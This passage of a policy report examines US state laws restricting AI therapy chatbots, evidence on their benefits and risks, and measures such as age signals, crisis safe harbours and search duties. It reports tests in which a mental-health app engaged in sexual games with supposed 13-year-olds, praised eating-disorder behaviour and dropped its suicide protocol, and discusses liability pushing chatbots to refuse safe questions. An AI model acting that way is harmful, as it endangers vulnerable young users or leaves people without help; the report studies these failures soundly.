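The strictest of the early laws, the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, took effect on August 1, 2025. Under the Act, nobody may "provide, advertise, or otherwise offer" therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The Act defines therapy as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental or behavioural health. The state's licensing department can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm and circumstances. Using such a service does not violate the Act.

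The Act also restricts how therapists use AI. They may use it for scheduling, billing and keeping notes, but they may not let it counsel clients or make therapeutic decisions on its own. They also may not let it "detect emotions or mental states". Read literally, that ban would stop a psychologist from using software that scans clients' messages between appointments for signs of suicidal thoughts.

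Aldhalimi (2026), in *Governing AI for Mental Health*, notes that the Act leaves physicians out of its definition of a licensed professional. A psychologist may therefore face limits on AI that a psychiatrist treating the same patient does not. Aldhalimi also objects that the Act makes no exception for tools authorised by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. Such an exception would not yet have made a difference for generative AI, because the FDA's list of 1,614 AI-enabled devices in September 2026 included no generative AI product for a mental health condition, according to Moen (2026) in *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*.

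The Act exempts self-help material that is not presented as therapy. It also exempts peer support, but only from people who have experienced mental illness or recovery from drug use, so a chatbot cannot qualify.

The text does not mention general chatbots. Shastri (2025) reports in the Associated Press story *People are talking to this AI startup's cartoon panda* that many of the state laws do not cover chatbots such as ChatGPT, which companies do not explicitly market for therapy. The wording leaves some doubt, since a long conversation about depression might "improve" someone's mental health however the company markets the product. But a company that never offers therapy has a much better defence than one that advertises an AI therapist. In practice, ChatGPT can still comfort a teenager in Chicago after a break-up or explain what a panic attack is.

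### Nevada, Utah and the later laws

Other states have chosen different targets. The table follows *State Laws on AI Therapy and Mental-Health Chatbots* (Moen, 2026), a survey published by the app company Veisund.

| State | In force | Main rule for companies | Penalty per violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | May 2025 | Mental health chatbots must disclose that they are AI; no selling of what users type | Up to $2,500 |
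| Nevada | July 2025 | No AI that claims to be a therapist or is "specifically programmed" to provide professional mental health care | Up to $15,000 |
| Illinois | August 2025 | No therapy unless a licensed professional conducts it | Up to $10,000 |
| Tennessee | July 2026 | No advertising of AI as a qualified mental health professional | $5,000 |

The gap for general chatbots is clearer in Nevada's law than in Illinois's, because Nevada's uses the phrase "specifically programmed" and companies program general chatbots for many purposes. Nevada also forbids schools to use AI in place of a counsellor, psychologist or social worker.

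Utah allows mental health chatbots, and a company that files a safety policy gains a defence if the state accuses it of a violation. Aldhalimi objects that this makes the clinical safety measures voluntary. To use the defence, a company must describe how licensed professionals helped develop the chatbot, but the law sets no minimum for their involvement.

Rhode Island copied most of the Illinois law in June 2026, and Vermont passed its own version the same month. By November, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) also listed Colorado and Maine. The total depends on what counts as a ban. Ruder includes Tennessee, where a company can apparently comply by changing its advertisements.

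California nearly joined them when its legislature passed a bill that, according to Senator Padilla's office, would have prohibited companies from offering therapy through a companion chatbot. The Senate approved the final version 40 to 0 and the Assembly 74 to 1, but the governor vetoed it on September 30, 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). California law already prohibits AI from implying that a licensed professional is providing the care, according to an Assembly committee's analysis of the bill.

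Companies can also face action under older laws. Texas and Pennsylvania have pursued chatbot companies under consumer protection and medical licensing rules, Quartz (2026) reports. A lawsuit in California alleges that ChatGPT's advice to a man about his treatment broke state law (CBS News, *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*). If such suits succeed, companies will have more reason to make general chatbots refuse questions about mental health, even in states without a ban.

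### Which services left, and what they blamed

The clearest withdrawal was by Ash, an app that its maker, Slingshot, marketed as the "first AI designed for therapy". Within days of the Illinois law, Ash stopped people in the state from setting up a profile. Its notice said the state was still working out its policies and "we've decided not to operate in Illinois", according to Axios' *Illinois blocks AI from being your therapist* (2025). A later notice urged users to email their legislators and blamed "misguided legislation" for banning apps like Ash while leaving unregulated chatbots "free to cause harm".

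Ash had an interest in saying so, but the law does work the way it described. No figures show how many people in Illinois lost access to Ash, or whether they moved to ChatGPT, found a therapist or gave up.

Earkick, whose chatbot appears as a cartoon panda, stayed in Illinois. Its chief executive called the law "very muddy". In September 2025 the company stopped calling the panda an "empathetic AI counselor" and began calling it a "chatbot for self care". Shastri does not report that the law was the reason, though the risk of a fine makes that plausible. The new label may stop some users from mistaking the panda for a qualified therapist, but it does not make the chatbot's answers safer.

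Two larger disappearances probably had causes other than state bans. Earkick vanished from Apple's App Store in April 2026, and Youper, which had more than 3 million users, left both Apple's and Google's stores later that month. A state ban is a weak explanation for an app that disappears everywhere. Youper also left shortly after Common Sense Media, which was testing both apps, sent the companies its preliminary findings. Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* reports that neither company warned its users, referred them elsewhere or explained itself in public. A therapist who dropped patients this way could face a malpractice suit. These cases show that users can lose such an app overnight without any ban.

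### How many people ask chatbots for help

Surveys agree that the practice is common but not on how common, partly because they ask different questions.

| Group | Use | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adolescents and young adults | Mental health advice from generative AI | 13% | Aldhalimi |
| Americans aged 12–21 | Advice when sad, angry or stressed | Nearly 20% | Legal Examiner |
| US young adults | Mental health support from AI chatbots or apps | About 30% | Common Sense Media |
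| US adults | Emotional support or advice | About 10% | Legal Examiner |
| UK respondents | Emotional support in the past year | About a third | JCOTS |

Feeling sad or stressed is much more common than having a mental illness, so many of these users would never need a therapist. Legal Examiner's *AI Chatbots Used as Therapists, Companions* puts the second group at 8.2 million people. Illinois has about 4 percent of the US population, so its share would be roughly 300,000. Most of them could continue as before if they use general chatbots.

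In the first survey, 93 percent of those who had asked for the advice found it helpful, but they were only about 138 of the 1,058 people surveyed. Advice can also feel helpful without being good, and users may rate a flattering chatbot especially highly.

People use chatbots for therapeutic support mainly because they are cheap and convenient. In a survey by Sentio University, also described by Legal Examiner, 90 percent gave accessibility as a reason and 70 percent gave affordability. The survey's respondents cannot be typical, because 49 percent of them used AI in this way, several times the rate among American adults in other surveys.

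It is harder to establish how many of these people have nowhere else to go. About 40 percent of American adolescents who need mental health care receive none, according to Aldhalimi, but that figure covers all adolescents in need, not just those who use chatbots. Some users do have a therapist. In an American Psychological Association survey that JCOTS cites, 35 percent of psychologists said they had patients who used a chatbot as an additional mental health professional. Those patients would still have their psychologist under a ban, but a teenager on a waiting list might lose their only source of advice.

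### Trials that found a benefit

The best evidence for AI therapy comes from Therabot, a chatbot built by a team at Dartmouth College. In March 2025 the team published the first known randomised trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment. It enrolled 210 adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders and put the comparison group on a waiting list. After eight weeks, Therabot users had meaningfully milder symptoms than the waiting-list group. They also rated the chatbot as similar to a therapist.

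Random assignment makes it likely that Therabot caused the improvement. But the comparison group was on a waiting list, so the trial shows only that Therabot was better than waiting, and some of the benefit may have come from knowing that help had arrived. The researchers had trained Therabot on examples they wrote themselves, and a person monitored every conversation and intervened if an answer was harmful. The trial therefore cannot show that ChatGPT or an unsupervised app would do as well. Nicholas Jacobson, whose lab leads the research, told the Associated Press that larger studies were needed and that the field should be much more cautious.

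The evidence for commercial apps is weaker. Slingshot and researchers from New York University studied 300 users of Ash and reported less anxiety, depression and loneliness, according to ClearHealthCosts (2026), which mentions no comparison group. Many people start using such an app when they feel at their worst, so some would have improved without it.

The largest study of teenagers looked at Alongside, an app that schools provide. Common Sense Media reports that pupils felt less distressed at first, but that this improvement had disappeared by three months and the study found mostly no effect on depression, anxiety or loneliness. In adults, reviews that pool many trials found small to moderate improvements in depression that largely did not last. A short-lived benefit could still help someone through a bad week, but it is a poor substitute for treatment.

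### Tests that found dangerous answers

Common Sense Media and psychiatrists from Stanford tested five mental health apps between January and April 2026. Researchers posed as children aged 8 to 15 and exchanged more than 3,100 messages with the apps on subjects ranging from school stress to psychosis.

Wysa, which has 6 million users and accepts children from age 13, did worst of the three apps that received ratings. It played sexual games with supposed 13-year-olds and praised behaviour typical of eating disorders. It also let a teenager leave its suicide protocol after one denial, without following up. Common Sense Media rated Wysa an "unacceptable" risk, as it had ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI when used for mental health support by teenagers.

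The tests show that these failures can happen but not how often they happen to real users, because the testers deliberately included rare and serious conditions. The tests also did not measure whether anyone's health got worse. Popular Science's *Illinois' ban on AI therapy won't stop people from asking chatbots* describes a study that found a similar failure. A user who had just lost a job asked a therapy chatbot a factual question that hinted at suicide, and the chatbot expressed sympathy and then answered the question.

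An app can also harm users by reassuring them. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder often seek reassurance repeatedly, and the standard treatment teaches them to manage without it. A chatbot that reassures them at any hour reinforces the disorder. Common Sense Media makes a similar argument about anxiety, which people can prolong by avoiding what frightens them. A teenager who complains to a chatbot every evening may never have the difficult conversation they need to have with a friend.

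These results weaken Ash's complaint. Being built for therapy does not make an app safer than a general chatbot, so users who switch to a general chatbot are not always worse off. Human supervision seems to matter more. Common Sense Media gave the lowest risk rating to Sonar, another school service it tested, in which AI only suggests replies and a trained person writes to the pupil. The next lowest went to Alongside, where pupils talk to a chatbot but staff receive alerts.

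The Illinois law does not follow that distinction closely. It would stop a company from offering Therabot as therapy unless a licensed professional conducted the treatment, and someone who only monitors the conversations may not qualify. Jacobson complains that the state gives developers no clear way to prove that an app is safe and effective.

### Alerts to parents

Human supervision usually means that someone may tell a parent. When the testers simulated a crisis in Sonar or Alongside, a staff member phoned the supposed child's guardian within 15 minutes. In the most serious test of Alongside, staff also began a mandated report, which the law requires some professionals to make to the authorities when a child may be in danger. A consumer app may do neither. Earkick's chief executive said that nobody would call the police if a user told the app's panda chatbot about thoughts of self-harm.

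A fast call can save a child who has already taken an overdose. But a child who expects that call may keep quiet, as may one who expects a parental notice under Adam's Law.

The best-known evidence on this is a survey of 950 girls under 18 at Planned Parenthood clinics in Wisconsin, which Reddy and colleagues published in the medical journal JAMA in 2002. Fifty-nine percent of the girls said that if the clinic had to tell their parents they were seeking prescription contraceptives, they would stop using some or all of its sexual health services, or would delay tests or treatment for infections.

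The survey measured intentions, and some of the girls would probably have come back when they needed treatment. Girls who already use such a clinic may also be unusually keen to hide this from their parents. And the hypothetical rule covered every request for contraceptives, whereas a chatbot company can limit alerts to serious danger. So the 59 percent is not an estimate of how many teenagers would stop confiding in a chatbot, but it makes it hard to assume that the number would be small.

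The newer tests of chatbots cannot fill this gap, because researchers played the children. They had no secret to protect and knew that no parent would be angry. Chatbots can also raise false alarms or miss real risks. The chatbot Alongside labelled at least one message about suicidal thoughts "Risk Level: None", which could have led a school counsellor to overlook it.

How a service handles the alert may affect whether a teenager trusts it again. Sonar's staff told the child they were contacting a guardian and kept the conversation going. They can also decide that a parent is the wrong person to call. Alongside tells pupils exactly which answers the school will see and asks whether they want to add a message. If a general chatbot automatically alerted a linked parent, no one would judge whether that parent was the right person to contact unless the company employed people to review the alerts.

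Researchers could measure the effect by turning on alerts for a randomly chosen half of the families who agree to take part. If teenagers with alerts mentioned self-harm to the chatbot less often than those without, but reported it just as often in a confidential survey, the alerts would be keeping them from talking about it. The study would also have to count how many children got help because an alert informed a parent.

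### Do people contact the crisis line?

Most chatbot safety laws rely on referring users to a crisis line, but it is unclear how many people contact one after a chatbot gives them the number. Common Sense Media did not test whether teenagers follow such advice, or whether the crisis lines that chatbots recommend are effective.

The share of people who contact a crisis line after a chatbot refers them matters because ChatGPT alone has more than a million conversations about suicide every week. Suppose a chatbot gave a million people a crisis line's number. If 1 percent, or 10,000, made contact, the other 990,000 would have only whatever else the chatbot had said. If 20 percent did, crisis lines would need staff for 200,000 more conversations.

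At the lower rate, the rest of the chatbot's answer would matter far more than the referral, and a law that led companies to give only a phone number would leave nearly everyone without help. But a low rate would not prove that referrals are useless, because some people who mention suicide are not in immediate danger, and others may save the number for later or call a friend.

Companies could count how many users tap a link to call or text a crisis line. That count would miss people who dial from another phone and include some who hang up before anyone answers. Companies could also ask users the next day whether they had spoken to anyone, but those in the worst state may be the least likely to reply.

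### When a poor source of help is worse than none

Supporters of the bans dispute that people lose real help when an app closes. Kyle Hillman, who lobbied for the Illinois and Nevada laws through the National Association of Social Workers, told the Associated Press that offering a bot to someone with a serious illness because therapists are scarce is "such a privileged position". He compares AI therapy to a corner shop whose owner pretends to be a clinical social worker, and says the state would quickly close such a shop.

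On this view, a chatbot can make someone feel cared for just enough to put off seeing a doctor. The risk may be greater with an app that looks clinical, because a teenager who trusts it may not look for better help when it fails. Jacobson replies that the existing system is also failing people, so keeping things as they are does harm too.

An AI therapy app can help some users while delaying proper care for others, and whether a ban helps overall depends on how many people would otherwise have found that care. In a hypothetical group of 100 users, 40 would get no other help, and the app improves each one's health by 1 point. Another 20 would have seen a therapist sooner without the app, and the delay worsens each one's health by 3 points. The remaining 40 are unaffected. The app does 40 points of good and 60 points of harm, so a ban would help the group as a whole. If the app delayed care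 for only 10 people, the harm would fall to 30 points and a ban would leave the group worse off.

A trial that compares an app with a waiting list provides little evidence on whether the app delays professional care, because it does not show how many people would have looked for care if nobody had offered them the app. A better trial would randomly offer people an app, a general chatbot or help finding a therapist, then follow them for a year to record when they first saw a professional and how their symptoms changed.

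Researchers could run a cheaper test using the Illinois ban, because Ash blocked people there but, at first, not in neighbouring states. They could contact people who tried to sign up in Illinois and people who signed up in nearby states such as Indiana, and ask both groups six months later what help they had found. Comparing people who had joined in each state before August 2025 would show whether the states already differed. If the blocked group had seen therapists sooner, that would support Hillman's case. If most of them had gone to a general chatbot and were no closer to an appointment, that would be some evidence for Ash's complaint.

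## Design choices that reduce displacement

When a law drives out one service, what its users do next depends partly on how easily they can find another. Ash left Illinois but ChatGPT stayed, and Pornhub blocked users in American states where XVideos remained available. British courts made it possible to test directly how much the remaining options matter when they ordered internet providers to block one large piracy site in 2012 and another 72 by the end of 2014.

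### Blocking one piracy site or many

*The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) examines three rounds of website blocking by British internet providers. In May 2012 the providers blocked only The Pirate Bay, then the country's most popular piracy site. In November 2013 they blocked 19 video sites, and a year later another 53. The blocks did not remove any films from the internet, so anyone who found another route could still watch them. Visits to the blocked sites fell by roughly 80 to 90 percent each time.

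The blocks covered nearly the whole country, so the researchers used the same approach as the study of the Backpage and Craigslist shutdowns, comparing heavy users of the blocked sites with people who had used them little or not at all. For 2014 they had browsing records for 24,620 people over seven months. In simplified form, their model is:

log of expected visits = β × earlier visits to blocked sites × after + user effect + month effect

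"Earlier visits" is a person's monthly average before the block. For paid streaming sites such as Netflix, β was 0.0104 in 2014, so someone who had visited the blocked sites 10 times a month made about 11 percent more visits to paid sites than they otherwise would have.

The table shows the estimated changes among people who had used the blocked sites. Torrent sites help users download files from one another, while file-hosting sites store the films themselves.

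| | The Pirate Bay, 2012 | 19 sites, 2013 | 53 sites, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to paid streaming sites | No lasting change | +8% | +7% to +12% |
| Visits to other piracy sites | Rose on torrent sites | Fell on file-hosting sites only | Fell |
| Visits to VPN sites | Rose | Rose | No clear change |

Paid sites gained only a little, as the 7 to 12 percent increase in 2014 meant one extra visit per person every four to six months. The 2013 result is less certain, because the tracking company released only averages for ten groups of users, and the strictest statistical test gave p = 0.08. The actual fall in other piracy in 2014 is probably smaller than the estimate, since heavy users were already cutting back before the block.

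### Why the number of sites mattered

Danaher and colleagues attribute the difference to search costs, meaning the effort of finding a replacement, learning to use it and deciding whether to trust it. A viewer who knows three piracy sites can use the other two if her internet provider blocks one. If it blocks all three, she has to look for a new site that might infect her computer, and paying £6.99 a month for Netflix may be easier.

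The researchers also considered whether large blocks simply frightened people away from piracy. Fear should have reduced all kinds of piracy in 2013, but visits to torrent sites did not fall. Some of the blocked sites were collections of links to films on file-hosting sites. Losing them made file-hosting sites harder to use, but not torrent sites, which fits the search-cost explanation.

The number of blocked sites changed between 2012 and 2014, but so did the legal options. Netflix had reached Britain only in January 2012, so users of The Pirate Bay had fewer familiar alternatives that year. But an earlier study found that digital revenue from Hollywood films rose by 6.5 to 8.5 percent after the authorities shut down Megaupload, a huge file-hosting site, in 2012. Even then, some viewers were evidently willing to pay if piracy became hard enough.

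The effect may also fade, because a user has to find a new piracy site only once, while a subscription costs money every month. The study followed people for only three months after each block. The researchers' centre receives unrestricted gifts from the Motion Picture Association, which represents film studios, though they say the association had no control over the work.

How easily people could find alternatives helps explain some of the earlier cases. Backpage's users could find similar sites near the top of Google's results, and many Americans in states with age-check laws didn't need to search because they already used pornography sites that ignored the laws. But people who pirated content could switch to a cheap legal substitute, which a 14-year-old barred by law from pornography does not have.

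### Age signals from devices and app stores

A law can make it harder to switch to an unprotected service by applying one age setting to every app on a phone. California's Digital Age Assurance Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027 (Alajaji, 2026, *New York and California Age Gating Rules Go Into Effect*). A parent who sets up a child's device will enter the child's age or birth date. The operating system will then give apps only the user's age group: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 or 17, or adult.

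App developers must request this age signal, and the law then treats them as knowing the user's age. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1856* (2026) explains that this is meant to stop developers from deliberately ignoring that children use their apps. Facebook could do so under COPPA. The penalty is up to $2,500 per child for a negligent violation and up to $7,500 for an intentional one.

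The signal also spares users from sending identity documents to one site after another. Kelley Drye's *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety* contrasts it with site-by-site checks and the data breaches that have followed from them. However, the signal depends on the parent's honesty, and many parents helped their children lie to Facebook. A parent might hesitate more to lie here because a false age would remove the protections in every app at once, but a lie would also do more damage for the same reason.

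The main objection is that developers will use the information to exclude minors. EFF argues that a developer who learns that a user is a minor may become liable under other laws, and will find exclusion the safest response. COPPA had this effect on general-audience sites. The film industry asked California to let developers tell app stores to block downloads by minors. The committee objected that any developer could then avoid the rules for children by barring children, and that families would lose the choice. EFF also argues that a single age setting does not suit a shared family device.

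Another gap is that the signal does not reach websites. The committee's version of a follow-up bill would have required browsers to pass it to websites that must check ages under another law. Lawmakers dropped this requirement in July 2026 (Alajaji, *California Steps Back From Dangerous Expansion of its Age-Gating Law*, 2026), and the version that passed in August sends the signal only to apps (LegiScan, *California AB1856*, 2026). If an app turns a teenager away, they may therefore be able to open the same service in a browser.

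The think tank ITIF prefers a "child flag" that parents can switch on. Apps and websites with age-restricted material would have to check for the flag, and adults would not have to do anything. But a child whose parents never switch it on would count as an adult.

Nobody has yet measured whether device signals reduce harm or displacement. A Texas law requiring age checks in app stores took effect on June 4, 2026, but it exempts existing accounts, according to Tech Times' *Texas App Store Age Verification Active* (2026). Most teenagers who already had an account have probably noticed little change. Ofcom must publish a report on app stores and children by January 2027.

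### Duties on search engines

A search engine can make substitutes harder to find without blocking any site. The best evidence again comes from piracy. In a randomised experiment by Sivan and two co-authors, cited by Danaher and colleagues, moving pirate links to films lower in the search results significantly increased legal viewing of those films. This matters for Britain because Ofcom found that children can use search engines to find pornography sites that have no age checks.

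A law could require search engines to rank sites without age checks below sites that have them. This would be milder than blocking, since an adult who wanted a particular site could still type its address. It would do little about sites that people hear of outside search engines. For example, teenagers who lost their chats on Character.AI asked for alternatives on Reddit, and developers replied to them.

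The main risk of requiring search engines to protect children is over-compliance. A search engine that faces fines for showing pornography to children, but none for hiding a page about contraception, has an incentive to hide too much, like a school that sets its filter too strictly. Moving a page to the fifth screen of results can be almost as effective as blocking it, and the page's owner may never learn why visitors stopped coming. A duty limited to a published list of sites, with a right of appeal, would carry less risk than a general duty to protect children from harmful results.

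### Safer default settings

Another approach is to let children stay on a service but change how the service works for them. The UK Children's Code, which the country's data protection regulator has applied since September 2021, covers online services that under-18s are likely to use. Services should set children's privacy settings high and location tracking off by default, and avoid designs that nudge children into sharing more data. A teenager can usually change a default, so she has less reason to leave or lie about her age than if the service shut her out.

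Several large platforms changed their settings shortly before the deadline. Instagram made new accounts for under-16s private by default, and YouTube switched off autoplay for users aged 13 to 17. The code was probably one reason, but both companies made the changes in many countries and also faced pressure from American lawmakers. The changes are evidence that platforms can alter their defaults quickly, but not that children were safer as a result.

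Companies may also resist defaults that reduce the time people spend on a service. When British regulators called for safer design in 2026, Meta promised to extend some of its controls on sensitive content. Ofcom found that TikTok and YouTube did not commit to significant changes, according to Slaughter and May's *Protecting children online*.

The main objection to special defaults for children is that they apply only to users the service recognises as children. A default for everyone avoids this problem and needs no age check. Some rules for chatbots could work this way. ITIF describes companion chatbots that become "sad" or distant when a user fails to log in every day, and a Colorado law that prohibits rewards at unpredictable intervals. ITIF would rather let parents control such features. But many parents do not know which apps their children use, and few adults would mind if chatbots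 stopped complaining about their absence.

### Protecting good-faith answers in a crisis

A vague duty can lead a chatbot company to refuse questions it could safely answer, as the liability model illustrated. Lawmakers could instead define a narrow duty for conversations about suicide and protect companies that carry it out in good faith. Section 230 offers a partial precedent, but its good-faith clause protects services for removing material, whereas a chatbot company needs protection for giving a helpful answer.

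The effect of this safe harbour would depend largely on its conditions. If giving a crisis line's number is enough to qualify, a company's lawyers may worry that it would lose the protection if its chatbot did anything more. A better rule would protect a company whose chatbot gives the number and then keeps helping, for instance by suggesting what to say to a friend in danger. It would not protect encouragement of self-harm, or a fault that the company knew about and failed to correct.

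No study has measured how such a rule affects chatbots, and the existing examples are only loosely comparable. California's device law protects operating system providers and app stores from liability for a wrong age signal if they make a good-faith effort to comply. Utah's law on mental health chatbots is more comparable. Its conditions include testing to ensure that the chatbot poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed professional, a standard ITIF recommends as a model.

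Families of children who have died could reasonably object that a safe harbour would protect a company that followed every listed step while its chatbot did harm in a way nobody had listed. Regular independent tests would reduce this risk, especially if a company lost its protection when its chatbot gave too many dangerous answers or refused too many safe questions. Small companies might struggle to pay for the tests.

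ITIF also suggests restricting how general chatbots discuss suicide unless they meet the standards for mental health services. This could protect users from poor advice, but someone who confides in ChatGPT late at night may not open a different app if ChatGPT won't discuss suicide.

### Planning the evaluation before the law starts

Lawmakers also influence how much people can learn from a law. The simplest step is to collect data before it takes effect. Ofcom's *Children's online experiences research report* (2026) uses surveys from before and after Britain's child-safety duties began. The main survey covered 3,142 children in March and April 2025, about three months before the duties began, and 3,387 in November and December. Australia's regulator also surveyed families before the country's ban.

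Ofcom did not collect a baseline for every question. It first surveyed pornography users about VPNs and age checks in September 2025, and children about VPNs in March 2026. Both surveys came after the duties took effect in July 2025, so they could not record what people did before. A legislature could avoid such gaps by listing the likely side effects in the law and funding a measurement of each before the duties take effect.

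Even with a baseline, the effects of a national law are harder to study than those of the American pornography laws, because no part of the country is without the law for comparison. A government could create a comparison by introducing a new default setting in randomly chosen regions a few months before the rest. Delaying a measure that might save lives would be harder to justify, unless the government could not introduce it everywhere at once anyway.

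Congress planned too little research on FOSTA's effects. It required GAO to report on victims' lawsuits and restitution three years after the law passed, but ordered no study of people who sold sex. The SAFE SEX Workers Study Act, which Senators Warren, Sanders and Wyden co-sponsored, would have required one. Its sponsors introduced it 20 months after Backpage closed, so even if Congress had passed it immediately, researchers would have had to rely on people's memories of their lives before the closures.

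If Congress had included the study in FOSTA, researchers could have recruited participants through health clinics before the sites closed and found them again afterwards. The study would have needed strong guarantees of confidentiality, since few people will answer a federal survey about work that could get them arrested.

A review date can ensure that legislators look at a law's results. The review works best if the law states beforehand which results would count as failure, because otherwise supporters and critics can each choose a convenient measure. One review may not be enough, because a law's effects can change over time. Users of blocked piracy sites may find new ones after a few months, while a ban on social media may work better for children who have never joined.

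### Hosted chatbots and models on a user's own machine

Most of these measures could apply to a chatbot that runs on a company's servers, but they are much less effective when someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own computer.

| Measure | Chatbot on a company's servers | Model on the user's own machine |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking many services together | Makes unsafe companion sites harder to reach | Can hinder downloads, but not use of an existing copy |
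| Age signal from the device | Tells an app that the user is a child | Fails if the software ignores the signal or the system sends none |
| Duty on search engines | Makes unsafe services harder to find | Can make altered models harder to find |
| Safer defaults | The company can set and update them | They last until someone removes them |
| Safe harbour for crisis answers | Reduces the company's reason to refuse | Has no effect, because no company handles the conversation |
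| Evaluation | Researchers can test answers and use company records | Researchers can test the model but must survey its users |

California's amended device law exempts anyone who distributes an operating system under a licence that lets others copy, change and share it, which covers most versions of Linux. EFF had campaigned for such an exemption because volunteers who write free software cannot easily run an age system or pay penalties. The exemption is sensible for them, but it leaves a gap, because a teenager who runs an open model on Linux may have no age signal on either the computer or the chatbot.

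Safer defaults are the most promising measure for downloaded models. If a developer trains a model to respond well to someone in crisis, every copy keeps that training unless a user alters it. Safer defaults do not help people who deliberately look for an altered version. The only obstacle for them may be the effort of finding one, and they need to download it only once.

### Fewer access limits or stronger enforcement

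Some critics think limits on access target the wrong problem. EFF would replace age checks with a privacy law that gives users of all ages control over their data. ITIF argues that age checks and bans cut children off from the benefits of a service instead of reducing its risks. Fraser and colleagues would keep some "locks and blocks" (age limits and content filters), but think these don't address the power that companies gain by controlling an intimate relationship. They propose an open-ended duty of care towards users of companion chatbots.

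These critics disagree about the remedy. An open-ended duty could cover manipulative designs that nobody has invented yet, but ITIF expects vague duties like this to cause over-compliance. A specific ban, such as one on AI companions that punish users for being away, would be easier to obey without over-complying, but companies could also get around it more easily.

Supporters of stronger enforcement see displacement as a reason to act against more services, arguing that users move because governments target a few and leave the rest alone. The Communications of the ACM column proposes that American courts order the blocking of many foreign sites, with safeguards. A court would review each case and publish its decision, a site could apply for removal from the list, and blocking would cover only foreign sites whose main purpose or effect is illegal activity. The last condition would protect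 a general service such as Reddit, but it would also prevent courts from blocking a companion app where most conversations are lawful and a few are dangerous.

According to the column, it is reasonable to assume that the piracy results extend to drug markets and trafficking sites. That is uncertain, because customers of those sites have no legal alternative comparable to Netflix. Teenagers who want a companion chatbot could have a legal alternative if lawmakers allowed companies to offer a safer version. Blocking the most dangerous apps would then leave teenagers a safer option, whereas a ban on all companion chatbots would leave them only the services and models that don't comply.
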